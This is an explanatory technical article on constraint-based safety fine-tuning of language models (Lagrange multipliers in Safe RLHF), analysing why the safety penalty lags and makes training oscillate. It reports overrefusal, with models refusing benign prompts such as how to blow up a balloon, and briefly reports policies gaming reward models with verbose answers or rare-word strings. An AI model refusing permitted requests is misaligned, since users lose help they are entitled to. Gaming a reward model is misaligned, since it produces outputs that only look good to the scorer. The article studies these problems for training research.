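# Why constraint-based safety training oscillates between overcaution and violation

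## Safety as a constraint in language-model fine-tuning

Constraint-based safety training fine-tunes a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harmfulness under a limit. During training, software scores the average harmfulness of the model's answers, then raises the weight of a safety penalty if the average is over the limit and lowers it if not. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool in constrained optimisation. The approach comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains controllers for machines, such as robots and drones, that have to stay within safety limits. A known weakness is that the weight may not settle, so the model can swing back and forth during training between refusing needlessly when the weight is too high and giving harmful answers when it is too low.

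### Learning from human feedback

The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained model, which can only continue text, to answer questions and follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Today's leading models go through many other training stages, but developers still usually use RLHF to teach preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

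A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). It is trained on data in which people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between them predicts which answer people pick. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88 percent. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning.

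In the reinforcement learning step, the language model is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. These steps then repeat with new answers from the updated policy.

Left to itself, this loop goes wrong. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards whatever the approximation overrates. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and strings of rare words that happen to raise the score. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this step. The policy then maximises

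average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in many requests, since the harmless response to a dangerous request is to withhold help. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) notes that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. The hard part is distinguishing dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

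In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on safety examples that open with a stock refusal and then explain it. The resulting model declined to answer both "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?", and urged caution when handling balloons. It complied with only 2 percent of the prompts in each of two harmful test sets, as intended, but it also complied with only 39 and 41 percent of the prompts in two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

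Refusing the balloon question is overrefusal, and answering the house question would be underrefusal. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, define the two errors formally by giving each prompt a correct label, "refuse" or "answer". A model overrefuses when it refuses a prompt labelled "answer", and underrefuses when it does not refuse a prompt labelled "refuse". Their definition sorts every response into refusal or non-refusal, but models sometimes refuse only in part. Röttger and colleagues also counted these partial refusals, such as a response that declines to endorse "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time there. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of their 250 safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 percent. This section counts partial refusals of safe prompts as overrefusal too. Such behaviour has become less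 prominent since 2023, according to Lambert, as developers narrowed the range of harms they train against.

Among finished models, those that refuse more benign prompts do not consistently give fewer unsafe answers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 percent of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on both. A model that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones can make fewer errors of both kinds.

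But these comparisons are between models with different training data and developers, so they don't show what happens when a developer increases the safety pressure on a single model. In that case, the conflict is real. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the typical result, which is that strengthening a model's refusal of toxic prompts can also make it refuse more harmless ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Constraint-based training repeatedly adjusts this kind of pressure on one model.

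### Helpfulness under a cost limit

Ordinary RLHF asks people which answer is better overall. For the house question, each rater must decide how much a thorough answer should count against a safe one, and the reward model learns a mixture of their decisions. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. Raters first marked each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asked how to become a serial killer, a model might produce a detailed plan or a refusal; the plan would rank higher for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. Raters agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

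The team trained two models on the two sets of labels. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, as described above. The cost model learned to score harmfulness, c(x, y), with higher numbers for more harmful answers. Rankings alone would have left the cost scale without a fixed zero point, as they do with rewards, and a limit on such a scale would be meaningless. So the team also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, which set zero as the boundary, so that unsafe answers should score above it and safe answers below.

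With a fixed zero, the natural demand is that c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the policy might give. Dai and colleagues started from this demand and then gave it up, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee something about all possible answers. They replaced it with a condition on the average. Write R for the policy's average reward and C for its average cost, both taken over the training prompts and the answers that the policy samples. The constrained problem is then

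maximise R subject to C ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. (Dai and colleagues write d with the opposite sign, on the other side.) They set the limit at 0 in the first of their three rounds of training and at −3 in the later two, which asks for answers that are on average clearly safe and not just borderline. An average can of course hide individual bad answers behind many good ones.

This formulation is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "standard constrained RLHF objective", and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) builds on it to develop a method that works after training.

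### The multiplier as a price

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a number. They have no built-in way to respect a side condition, so the condition has to go into the number. The Lagrangian does this by subtracting a charge for exceeding the limit:

L = R − λ × (C − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the weight of the safety penalty. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a learned price of constraint violation, and the comparison is a good one. Suppose a detailed answer to the house question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. With λ at zero, harm is free and the detailed answer wins by 3 to 0. At a price of λ the detailed answer is worth 3 − 4λ and the refusal 3λ, so the refusal pulls ahead once λ passes 3/7, or about 0.43. (The figures are invented, and the KL penalty, left out here, would keep some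 probability on the losing answer.)

λ differs from an ordinary weight because the optimization sets its value, choosing the policy to maximize L and λ to minimize it. If the average cost is above the limit, the bracketed term is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so a policy that breaks the limit cannot be a solution. If the average cost is below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0 and the penalty vanishes. At a solution, therefore, either the most rewarding policy already satisfies the limit and λ is zero, or the policy's average cost equals the limit and λ has whatever positive value keeps it there.

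The obvious alternative is to fix the weight in advance and train on r(x, y) − ν × c(x, y), with ν a constant. Dai and colleagues tested this for comparison, using seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. The wide range reflects how hard it is to choose the weight in advance. The right weight depends on the scales of the reward and cost models, the mix of prompts and the model at the start of training, but a developer can't calculate it from these. In practice, the developer has to guess a weight, train, measure the average cost and guess again. With a constraint, the developer sets the acceptable average cost, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight during the run.

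One advantage of a fixed weight is that it does not change during training, so the policy faces the same trade-off between reward and cost from the first update to the last. The constrained method adds only a procedure for finding the right multiplier, λ. For any given λ, the term λ × d is a constant that does not affect which policy is best, so a fixed weight that happened to equal the right multiplier would lead to the same policy.

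### Updating policy and multiplier in turn

That procedure alternates between two updates. First, with λ held where it is, the policy samples answers, the reward and cost models score them, and the optimiser shifts the policy towards answers with a high value of r − λc, subject to the KL penalty. Then the policy stays put, the training software estimates its average cost, and the multiplier moves:

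λ ← max(0, λ + step × (cost − limit))

The step sets how far the multiplier λ moves for a given breach. Suppose the limit is 0, the step is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. If the average cost is 2, λ rises to 0.7, and the next policy update penalizes harmful answers more heavily. If the average cost is −1, λ falls to 0.4. If it equals the limit, λ doesn't change. The maximum with zero keeps λ from turning negative, because a negative λ would reward the policy for harmful answers.

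Bista's textbook gives the rule in this plain form, which recurs throughout the field. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it for agents that see only part of their surroundings, and *CSPO* (2026) describes this alternating scheme as the basis of many safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Dai and colleagues used a variant that adjusts the logarithm of λ.

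Moving λ in small steps is supposed to keep the penalty from jumping between extremes. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if λ is capped and set outright to the value that minimizes L for the current policy, it flips between its extremes at the cost limit. A tiny change in the policy's average cost could then take the penalty from nothing to its maximum.

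There are decent reasons to expect constraint-based methods to work. If the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded, average cost is a weighted sum of the policy's answer probabilities, and the objective is concave in those probabilities, so it has no false peaks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses these properties to replace the search over all policies with a search for one number, the best value of the multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for harm. A right value of λ therefore exists, and each update moves λ in a sensible direction, raising it when the policy is too harmful and lowering it when the policy is safer than required. Dai and colleagues expected λ to respond quickly to any change in the policy's harmfulness, and thought this would prevent training from overemphasising one goal at the expense of the other.

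Bista, however, warns that this kind of training can oscillate. If λ adjusts too slowly, the policy breaks the limit, and if it adjusts too aggressively, the policy becomes overly conservative. Yu and colleagues also report that the gradual updates can oscillate, and they attribute this to λ and the policy each continually changing in response to the other. The oscillation needs explaining because a suitable value of λ exists and every correction pushes the policy towards the limit.

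## Why the safety penalty lags behind the model

Lag is the delay between a change in the model's behaviour and the matching change in the multiplier λ, and it is clearest at turning points. Suppose the policy's average cost rises above the limit, peaks and then falls back to the limit. Without lag, the penalty would be heaviest when the answers were most harmful. But the usual update rule raises λ for as long as the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit. The number of updates between the two peaks measures the lag.

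This delay comes partly from the arithmetic of the rule, and partly from how the training software measures cost and how slowly the policy changes.

### A running total of past breaches

As long as λ stays above zero, the rule only adds. After any number of updates,

λ now = λ at the start + step × (sum of all past values of cost − limit)

An invented run shows what follows from this. The step is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5.

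| Update | Cost minus limit | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | +3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | −2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.5 |

The cost peaks at update 2, but λ peaks at update 4, when the policy exactly meets the limit. At update 6 the policy is well inside the limit, yet λ is still nearly twice its starting value. If 0.5 was the right value all along, λ can return to it only through a run of answers safer than the developer asked for. The excesses over the limit add up to 7, so the shortfalls must too. The reverse happens after a safe spell, when λ has fallen too low and the next breach begins under a light penalty.

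In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identified this rule as integral control, meaning feedback that acts on accumulated error. In one of their runs, a simulated four-legged robot learned to press buttons while avoiding hazards. Its cost and its multiplier, λ, oscillated throughout training, with λ lagging cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). A running total should lag by this much, because it keeps growing until the wave it adds up falls to zero, a quarter of a cycle after the peak. For a wave of a given length, a larger step makes λ swing further but no sooner.

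### The floor at zero

The running total λ cannot fall below zero. If an update would make it negative, the rule sets it to zero, so any further safe behaviour is not counted and doesn't delay the penalty for a later breach. Suppose the step size is 0.1, λ starts at 0.5, and the policy's cost stays 1 below the limit for 100 updates. Without the floor, λ would end at −9.5, and the policy would have to exceed the limit by 1 for 95 updates before λ returned to zero. With the floor, λ reaches zero after five updates and stays there until the first breach, which raises it immediately.

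The floor therefore shortens the lag at the start of a breach but doesn't remove it. If the policy needs a λ of 1 to stay within the limit and exceeds the limit by 1 at each update, λ still takes ten updates to rise from zero to 1.

The plain rule sets no matching ceiling on the penalty. If a policy starts training far above the limit, the penalty keeps growing while the policy learns to comply, and the whole buildup then has to be reversed. Some developers cap the penalty, for this reason or others. Yu and colleagues set their cap at 10.

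### Old measurements

Training software estimates the policy's average cost by scoring a sample of answers and averaging the scores, so the estimate is noisy. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 4, the average of 64 of them will typically be off by about 0.5. When the true average is near the limit, an error of that size can easily push λ in the wrong direction.

The usual way to reduce noise is to average over more data, which in training means including older data. Averaging over the last ten such batches cuts the typical error to about 0.16, but the answers come from policies that are on average 4.5 updates old. If the true cost is rising by 0.2 per update, this lag makes the average 0.9 too low.

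Implementations differ in how they average the cost and when they update λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the standard algorithm as averaging the cost over the episodes completed in the current epoch (one stretch of training), then restarting the average in the next. In OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, λ changes only after a full round of policy updates, according to the documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, so the policy may change many times while λ stays fixed. Dai and colleagues kept a moving average of the cost model's scores, but their paper doesn't report the length of that average or any delay between updates of λ, so the size of this part of the lag is unclear.

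The optimiser can also add delay. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* passes the breach through Adam, an optimiser that follows a moving average of recent gradients. With its usual settings, Adam still gives noticeable weight to gradients from ten updates ago.

Outdated cost estimates would delay the penalty even if it kept no running total of past breaches. Yu and colleagues consider a rule that recalculates λ from scratch at each update, setting it to zero if the policy meets the limit and in proportion to the breach if it doesn't. They point out that this penalty can still trail the policy when the cost estimates arrive late.

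### Slow by design

Many proofs that constrained training converges require λ to change slowly. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives such a proof for a method that updates three things at different speeds. The critic, a network that estimates future rewards and costs, changes fastest, followed by the policy and then λ. The proof can then treat λ as constant while the policy settles on its best response to it. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which limits a quantile of the cost instead of the average, makes λ the slowest to change for the same reason.

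Updating λ more slowly than the policy makes the mathematics tractable. While λ is constant, training the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward of r − λc. Once the policy has settled, the remaining violation shows which way λ should move. But these theorems describe where training ends up, and they allow a good deal of harm along the way. Stooke and colleagues note that when λ changes more slowly, many policy updates may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

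It is hard to tell from the published settings whether practice follows the theory. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using a learning rate of 0.000001 for the policy and 0.0001 for the multipliers. This hundredfold difference doesn't show that the multipliers adapted faster, because the policy's rate applies to billions of parameters whose small changes add up, while a multiplier depends on a single number. The paper also used Adam for the multipliers, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, however large the breach. A hundred updates would therefore shift that number by only about 0.01. Finding out which side is faster would require comparing how far the cost and the penalty move over the same stretch of training.

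In Dai and colleagues' first round of training, the policy's learning rate decayed on a cosine schedule, but they list only a single value for the learning rate of the multiplier, λ. If that value stayed constant, λ's learning rate rose relative to the policy's as the round went on, which is the opposite of what the proofs assume.

### A policy still in motion

Even a slowly changing λ is safe only if the policy keeps up with it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that, in principle, the best policy for a given λ has an exact formula. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

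Training can't set a neural network directly to that formula. The optimiser has to approach it by adjusting parameters, and the usual algorithms keep each adjustment small. Dai and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.1, which removes the incentive to change the probability of any token (a word or part of a word) by more than about 10 percent in one update. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) says that running the policy to convergence before every change in λ could take a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper analyses training in which the policy approximates the best response, and it guarantees only that such training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution.

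So the cost used to update λ usually comes from a policy that is still adapting to earlier increases in λ. λ then goes up again for a breach that those increases were already on course to remove. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a λ that starts at exactly the right value. The policy has not yet adapted to it and is still too harmful, so the measured cost is above the limit and the rule raises λ above that value.

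### Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule

Dai and colleagues' method, Safe RLHF, updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × J

J is the average cost minus the limit, and α is the multiplier step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive, so the rule needs no floor. The extra λ on the right appears because the derivative of λJ with respect to ln λ is λJ.

This changes the lag considerably. The figures below are calculated from the published rule, not measured in a training run. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²J per update. Dividing by −λ² gives the change in 1/λ, which is about −αJ and doesn't depend on λ. Under a steady breach, 1/λ therefore falls linearly. With J = 1 and α = 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 means lowering 1/λ from 10 to 1 at 0.04 per update, which takes 9/0.04 = 225 updates. With J = −1, lowering λ from 5 to 1 means raising 1/λ from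 0.2 to 1, which takes 20 updates.

| Change in λ | J | Updates under Safe RLHF's rule | Updates under the plain rule, same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | +1 | about 225 | 23 |
| 1 to 5 | +1 | about 20 | 100 |
| 5 to 1 | −1 | about 20 | 100 |
| 1 to 0.1 | −1 | about 225 | 23 |

This rule changes λ faster than the plain rule does when λ is high, and much more slowly when λ is low. A breach of 1 raises λ by about 4 percent per update when λ is 1, but by only 0.4 percent when λ is 0.1. On these figures, λ responds as quickly as Dai and colleagues expected only when it is fairly high.

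The balance between reward and cost in the policy's training signal changes a lot during the slow stretch. Dai and colleagues divide the training objective by 1 + λ, so cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ). The weight on cost is about 9 percent at λ = 0.1 and 50 percent at λ = 1.

The penalty therefore takes longer to return after a longer safe period. Under the plain rule, the floor means that λ can always climb back to 1 within 25 updates at J = 1, however long the policy has been safe. The logarithmic rule has no floor, so every safe update adds to 1/λ, and later breaches have to cancel the whole increase. Starting from λ = 1, 500 updates at J = −1 would take λ below 0.05, and restoring it would take about 500 updates at J = 1. How much this matters depends on whether λ gets that low in a real run. A policy only slightly inside the limit would take a very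 long time to bring it there, while one with an average cost 5 below the limit could take λ from 1 to 0.1 in about 45 updates.

At the upper end, λ can overshoot. If J stayed at 1, λ would rise from 1 to more than 100 in under 30 updates. Normally the policy would change and J would shrink long before that, but the paper lists no cap on λ in case it didn't. The first round used α = 0.01, which makes every wait in the table about four times as long.

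### Lag in multiplier networks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the same delay for instability. They train agents to be safe in every situation, not just on average, so each situation needs its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. In their account, λ lags behind rapid shifts in the policy's safety. The penalty then cycles between too low and far too high, and the policy alternates between violations and excessive caution.

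Using a network to set λ makes this worse because changing λ for one situation also changes it for similar ones. A heavy penalty next to an obstacle can spread to safe ground nearby. The policy also encounters different situations as it changes, and further training can then erase penalties for places that are still dangerous.

The ALaM method makes two changes, the first of which is a quadratic penalty. If F is the size of the breach in a given situation, an ordinary multiplier applies a penalty of λF, while ALaM applies λF + (ρ/2)F², where ρ is a positive weight. The ALaM penalty therefore rises at a rate of λ + ρF as the breach grows. If λ has lagged behind at 0.2, ρ is 5 and the breach is 0.4, that rate is already 2.2. During training, ρ grows by 1 percent at a time while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

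The second change is in how the network learns. The standard method adjusts the network's parameters to raise λ where there is a breach, but how much λ changes depends on the network's internal workings. ALaM first calculates the next target values for λ, max(0, λ + ρF), and then fits the network to them by regression.

The team compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated control tasks, such as driving to a goal past obstacles, with five random seeds each. Training oscillated markedly with both a single ordinary multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network. ALaM trained more steadily and had the best overall balance of reward and cost. When the team kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network in the standard way, the oscillations increased.

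That last result suggests that part of the instability came from the network, a problem Safe RLHF doesn't have because it uses a single λ. The experiments didn't include the reverse test, regression without the quadratic penalty, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from offsetting the lag. ALaM also doesn't speed up the multiplier, and its fast response comes entirely from the quadratic term. It updates the network only once every 200 policy steps because the update relies on the policy being close to convergence.

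### The case for a faster multiplier

A larger step size α would make λ respond sooner. Multiplying α by ten would cut the 225 updates in the table to about 23. The extreme version is to drop gradual steps and set λ at every update to the exact best value for the current policy.

Yu and colleagues found that this value flips between zero and the maximum at the cost limit. It flips because the average cost C is constant for a fixed policy, so the part of L that depends on λ, λ × (d − C), is a straight line in λ, with its lowest point at one end of the permitted range. With a cap of 10 and Safe RLHF's weighting, the weight on cost would jump from zero to 91 percent when a policy drifted from just under the limit to just over it. The jump occurs even when the cost is known exactly, so more accurate measurement would not prevent it. Noise makes the problem worse, because for a policy right at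 the limit, random variation between batches would determine whether the penalty was zero or the maximum.

The response is this extreme because the calculation treats the policy's harmfulness as fixed, regardless of λ. If the policy could adapt fully to each λ, a higher λ would make it less harmful. Under a KL penalty, harmfulness would fall smoothly, and some intermediate λ would put it exactly at the limit. Raising λ in small steps, and letting the policy adapt before measuring its harmfulness again, is a way to find that value without knowing in advance how the policy will react.

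A faster multiplier reduces the lag only as long as the policy can keep up. When Stooke and colleagues made theirs very fast, the penalty swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Yu and colleagues' remedy is to smooth out the jump in the best response. With the ordinary update rule, the largest step a training run can tolerate depends on how quickly the policy reacts to a new penalty and how old the estimates of constraint violation are.

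## When lag turns into oscillation

A late penalty doesn't always make training oscillate. With some settings, the policy breaks the limit once, comes back and stays there. With others, it crosses the limit again and again until training stops. There are four outcomes to tell apart:

| Outcome | What the average cost does |
|---|---|
| One overshoot | Passes the limit, turns back and settles without crossing to the other side |
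| Fading oscillation | Swings from one side of the limit to the other, less far each time |
| Lasting oscillation | Keeps swinging by about the same amount |
| Divergence | Swings further each time |

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. Overshoot also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that could use at most 30 percent of the connections in certain layers. With the plain multiplier rule, those layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, so training removed more connections than it had to.

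### A policy with one number

Even a policy with one parameter can overshoot and oscillate. Let that parameter, x, measure how readily the policy complies with risky requests. Its average cost is also x, and the cost limit is 1. Compliance earns a reward of x − (h/2)x², where the constant h sets how quickly the reward from additional compliance shrinks. With h = 0.5, the reward is highest at x = 2, twice the limit.

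The Lagrangian is x − (h/2)x² − λ(x − 1), and its slope in x is 1 − hx − λ. The policy climbs this slope with step size η while the multiplier follows the usual rule with step size α:

x ← x + η(1 − hx − λ)

λ ← λ + α(x − 1)

Both updates use the old values of x and λ. The two variables stop changing only at x = 1 and λ = 1 − h, which is 0.5 here.

Suppose η and α are both 0.1, x starts at 2, and λ starts at 0, as if a developer had first trained for reward alone and then added the constraint.

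| Step | x | λ | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Start |
| 19 | 0.96 | 1.19 | λ peaks |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.75 | x reaches its lowest point |
| 51 | 1.03 | 0.14 | λ reaches its lowest point |
| 64 | 1.27 | 0.38 | x peaks again |
| 82 | 1.00 | 0.69 | λ peaks again |
| 96 | 0.86 | 0.56 | x reaches its second low |

By the time x falls to the limit, λ is more than twice its correct value, so it pushes x down to less than half the limit. The oscillation fades over time, with each cycle taking about 63 steps and swinging about 27 percent as far as the one before.

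### The hidden spring

The explanation for the oscillation dates from 1988, when Platt and Barr worked out how to impose constraints on neural networks in *Constrained Differential Optimization*. They combined the equation for the network with the equation for the multiplier and got the equation of a mass on a spring with friction.

In the example this takes only a subtraction. Write v for the distance x moves in one step, which is η(1 − hx − λ). During that step x changes by v and λ changes by α(x − 1), so by the next step

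change in v = −ηh × v − ηα × (x − 1)

The left side is an acceleration. The first term on the right is friction, which opposes the movement and grows with h and the speed of x. The second term is the spring, which pulls x towards the limit and pulls harder the further away x is. Its stiffness, ηα, depends on how fast the multiplier reacts.

At the limit the spring exerts no force, but x is still moving. At step 19, x has just passed the limit and is falling by 0.07 per step because λ is still high. Only friction and the spring's pull back toward the limit can stop it.

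With many variables, the friction becomes a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how sharply a function curves. Platt and Barr form this matrix by adding the curvature of the objective to λ times the curvature of the constraint. They tracked the system's energy, the sum of a kinetic part that grows with speed and a potential part that grows with distance from the constraint. If the friction opposes movement in every direction, the system loses energy and, as long as it stays bounded, comes to rest on the constraint. They also found that strengthening the constraint first produces oscillation that fades, and that strengthening it further makes the oscillation faster and longer-lasting.

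### When swings appear and when they grow

A mass on a spring swings if friction is weak and creeps back if friction is strong. To find the boundary, suppose that every step multiplies the distance from the limit by the same number z. Putting this into the equation gives

z = 1 − ηh/2 ± √(η²h²/4 − ηα)

If the quantity under the root is negative, z is a complex number. Repeatedly multiplying by a complex number rotates a value as well as shrinking or stretching it, and the rotation makes x oscillate. The oscillation occurs when α > ηh²/4. In the example, this threshold is 0.00625, and α is sixteen times as large.

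Whether the swings fade depends on the squared size of z, which is 1 − η(h − α). For small η, the swings shrink if α is below h and grow if α is above it. In the example, the squared size is 0.96, so the swings shrink by about 2 percent per step.

Growth may look odd in a system with friction, but it comes from lag. The spring term uses the value of x from before the latest move. Rewritten for the newest x, the equation becomes

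change in v = −η(h − α) × v − ηα × (newest x − 1)

A reading that is one step old therefore reduces friction by an amount proportional to α. Once α exceeds h, the net friction is negative and adds energy to every swing.

The next table keeps η and h the same but starts at x = 1 with λ = 0. The policy begins exactly at the limit, and only the penalty is wrong.

| α | First peak of x | Steps per cycle | Swing left after one cycle |
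|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.77 | No cycle | None |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 63 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 36 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 26 | 114% |

The run in the first row overshoots only once and looks the calmest, but its total excess over the limit is by far the largest. λ has to climb from 0 to 0.5, and it rises by 0.005 per unit of excess, so the excess must total 100. With α at 0.1, the excesses add up to only about 10, even counting every later swing above the limit.

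In the last row, the swings would grow by 14 percent per cycle if λ could go negative. But λ has a floor at zero, and it stays there until x passes the limit again. By then the run is roughly back where it started, so the first swing repeats for as long as training lasts. A floor can turn divergence into lasting oscillation, so a training curve with steady swings may come from a system that is unstable at its solution.

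A faster multiplier doesn't always make the swings smaller. If the run starts at x = 2, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 drops the first low from 0.48 to 0.17, because λ builds up much more while x is falling. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier step size for a simulated four-legged robot, its cost oscillations became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. In the example, when only λ starts out wrong, raising α also makes the swings shorter and smaller, but they take longer to die out. Either the robot's training had some source of damping that the example lacks, or the remaining swings were too small and fast to see in the noise.

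### Older readings and fresher ones

Delayed cost readings reduce friction in the same way. If a reading is d updates older than in the basic example, the net friction is roughly η(h − (d + 1)α), assuming x moves at a steady speed in the meantime. With h = 0.5 and α = 0.1, this reaches zero at a delay of four updates. The exact boundary is just above four. With a delay of five and everything else unchanged, each swing is about 23 percent larger than the one before, until the floor limits the growth.

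Smoothing the readings can do the same damage. If λ responds to a moving average that gives 90 percent of its weight to the previous average and 10 percent to the new reading, each swing in the example is almost 50 percent larger than the last. Sohrabi and colleagues explain why momentum methods, which speed up ordinary training, can backfire when applied to a multiplier. With positive momentum, the multiplier can rise faster while the breach is shrinking, and it can keep rising after the policy has met the limit.

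The order of the updates also matters. If the software updates λ from the latest reading and then uses the new λ to move the policy, the spring term uses the newest x and the net friction returns to ηh. The threshold at α = h disappears, and 19 percent of the swing remains after each cycle instead of 27 percent. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend this order for constrained problems, partly because it needs no extra measurement.

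Most mathematical analyses assume for simplicity that both sides update together, but practitioners usually alternate. In *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied the difference near a solution, for problems with curvature on both sides. They proved that, with small enough steps, each alternating update multiplies any oscillating component by at most √((1 − ημ₁)(1 − ημ₂)), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the minimum curvatures of the two sides. The multiplier in the example has no curvature, and setting μ₁ = h and μ₂ = 0 gives √(1 − ηh), which is exactly the factor by which the example's oscillation shrinks at each step. But alternation removes only one update of lag, so it helps little if the cost estimates are ten updates old.

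### The KL penalty as friction

In the example, h is the curvature of the reward. In language-model training, average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of the policy's answer probabilities, so they are linear in the policy and have no curvature. The curvature comes from the KL penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* notes that this penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, while the objective stays linear in λ.

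If a prompt has only two possible answers and the policy gives the risky one with probability p, a KL penalty of weight β has a curvature of β/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4β. Halving β halves the curvature at any given p.

A weaker KL penalty therefore means less damping. Halving h in the example from 0.5 to 0.25, with everything else unchanged, raises the share of the swing that remains after a cycle from 27 to 62 percent. At h = 0.1, which equals α, the swings stop fading. So a developer who loosens the KL penalty to let the model learn more, without changing the multiplier's settings, may cause oscillation in a run that used to settle. But tightening the penalty holds the policy closer to the reference model and may keep it from learning to be helpful.

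### No curvature at all

With h = 0, the reward is x, and the Lagrangian becomes x − λ(x − 1). Mathematicians call this case bilinear because it is a straight line in x for any fixed λ and in λ for any fixed x. The system still has a restoring force, but it no longer has any damping.

If x and λ update together with the same step size α, then z = 1 ± iα. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* gives the general form, 1 ± iασ, where σ measures how strongly x and λ affect each other. The magnitude of z is above 1 however small the steps are, so x and λ spiral outwards. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the spiral widens by about 37 percent per turn. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved the same result for a toy version of networks that learn to produce realistic images. When the two sides took turns updating, the values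 circled the solution without reaching it.

Platt and Barr ran into this problem when recovering a coded message from a noisy signal. Their objective was linear, and the network's oscillations did not decay. They added a penalty on the squared violation, which damped the oscillations at any strength from 0.02 to 2. In the example, a penalty of (c/2)(x − 1)² adds c to h.

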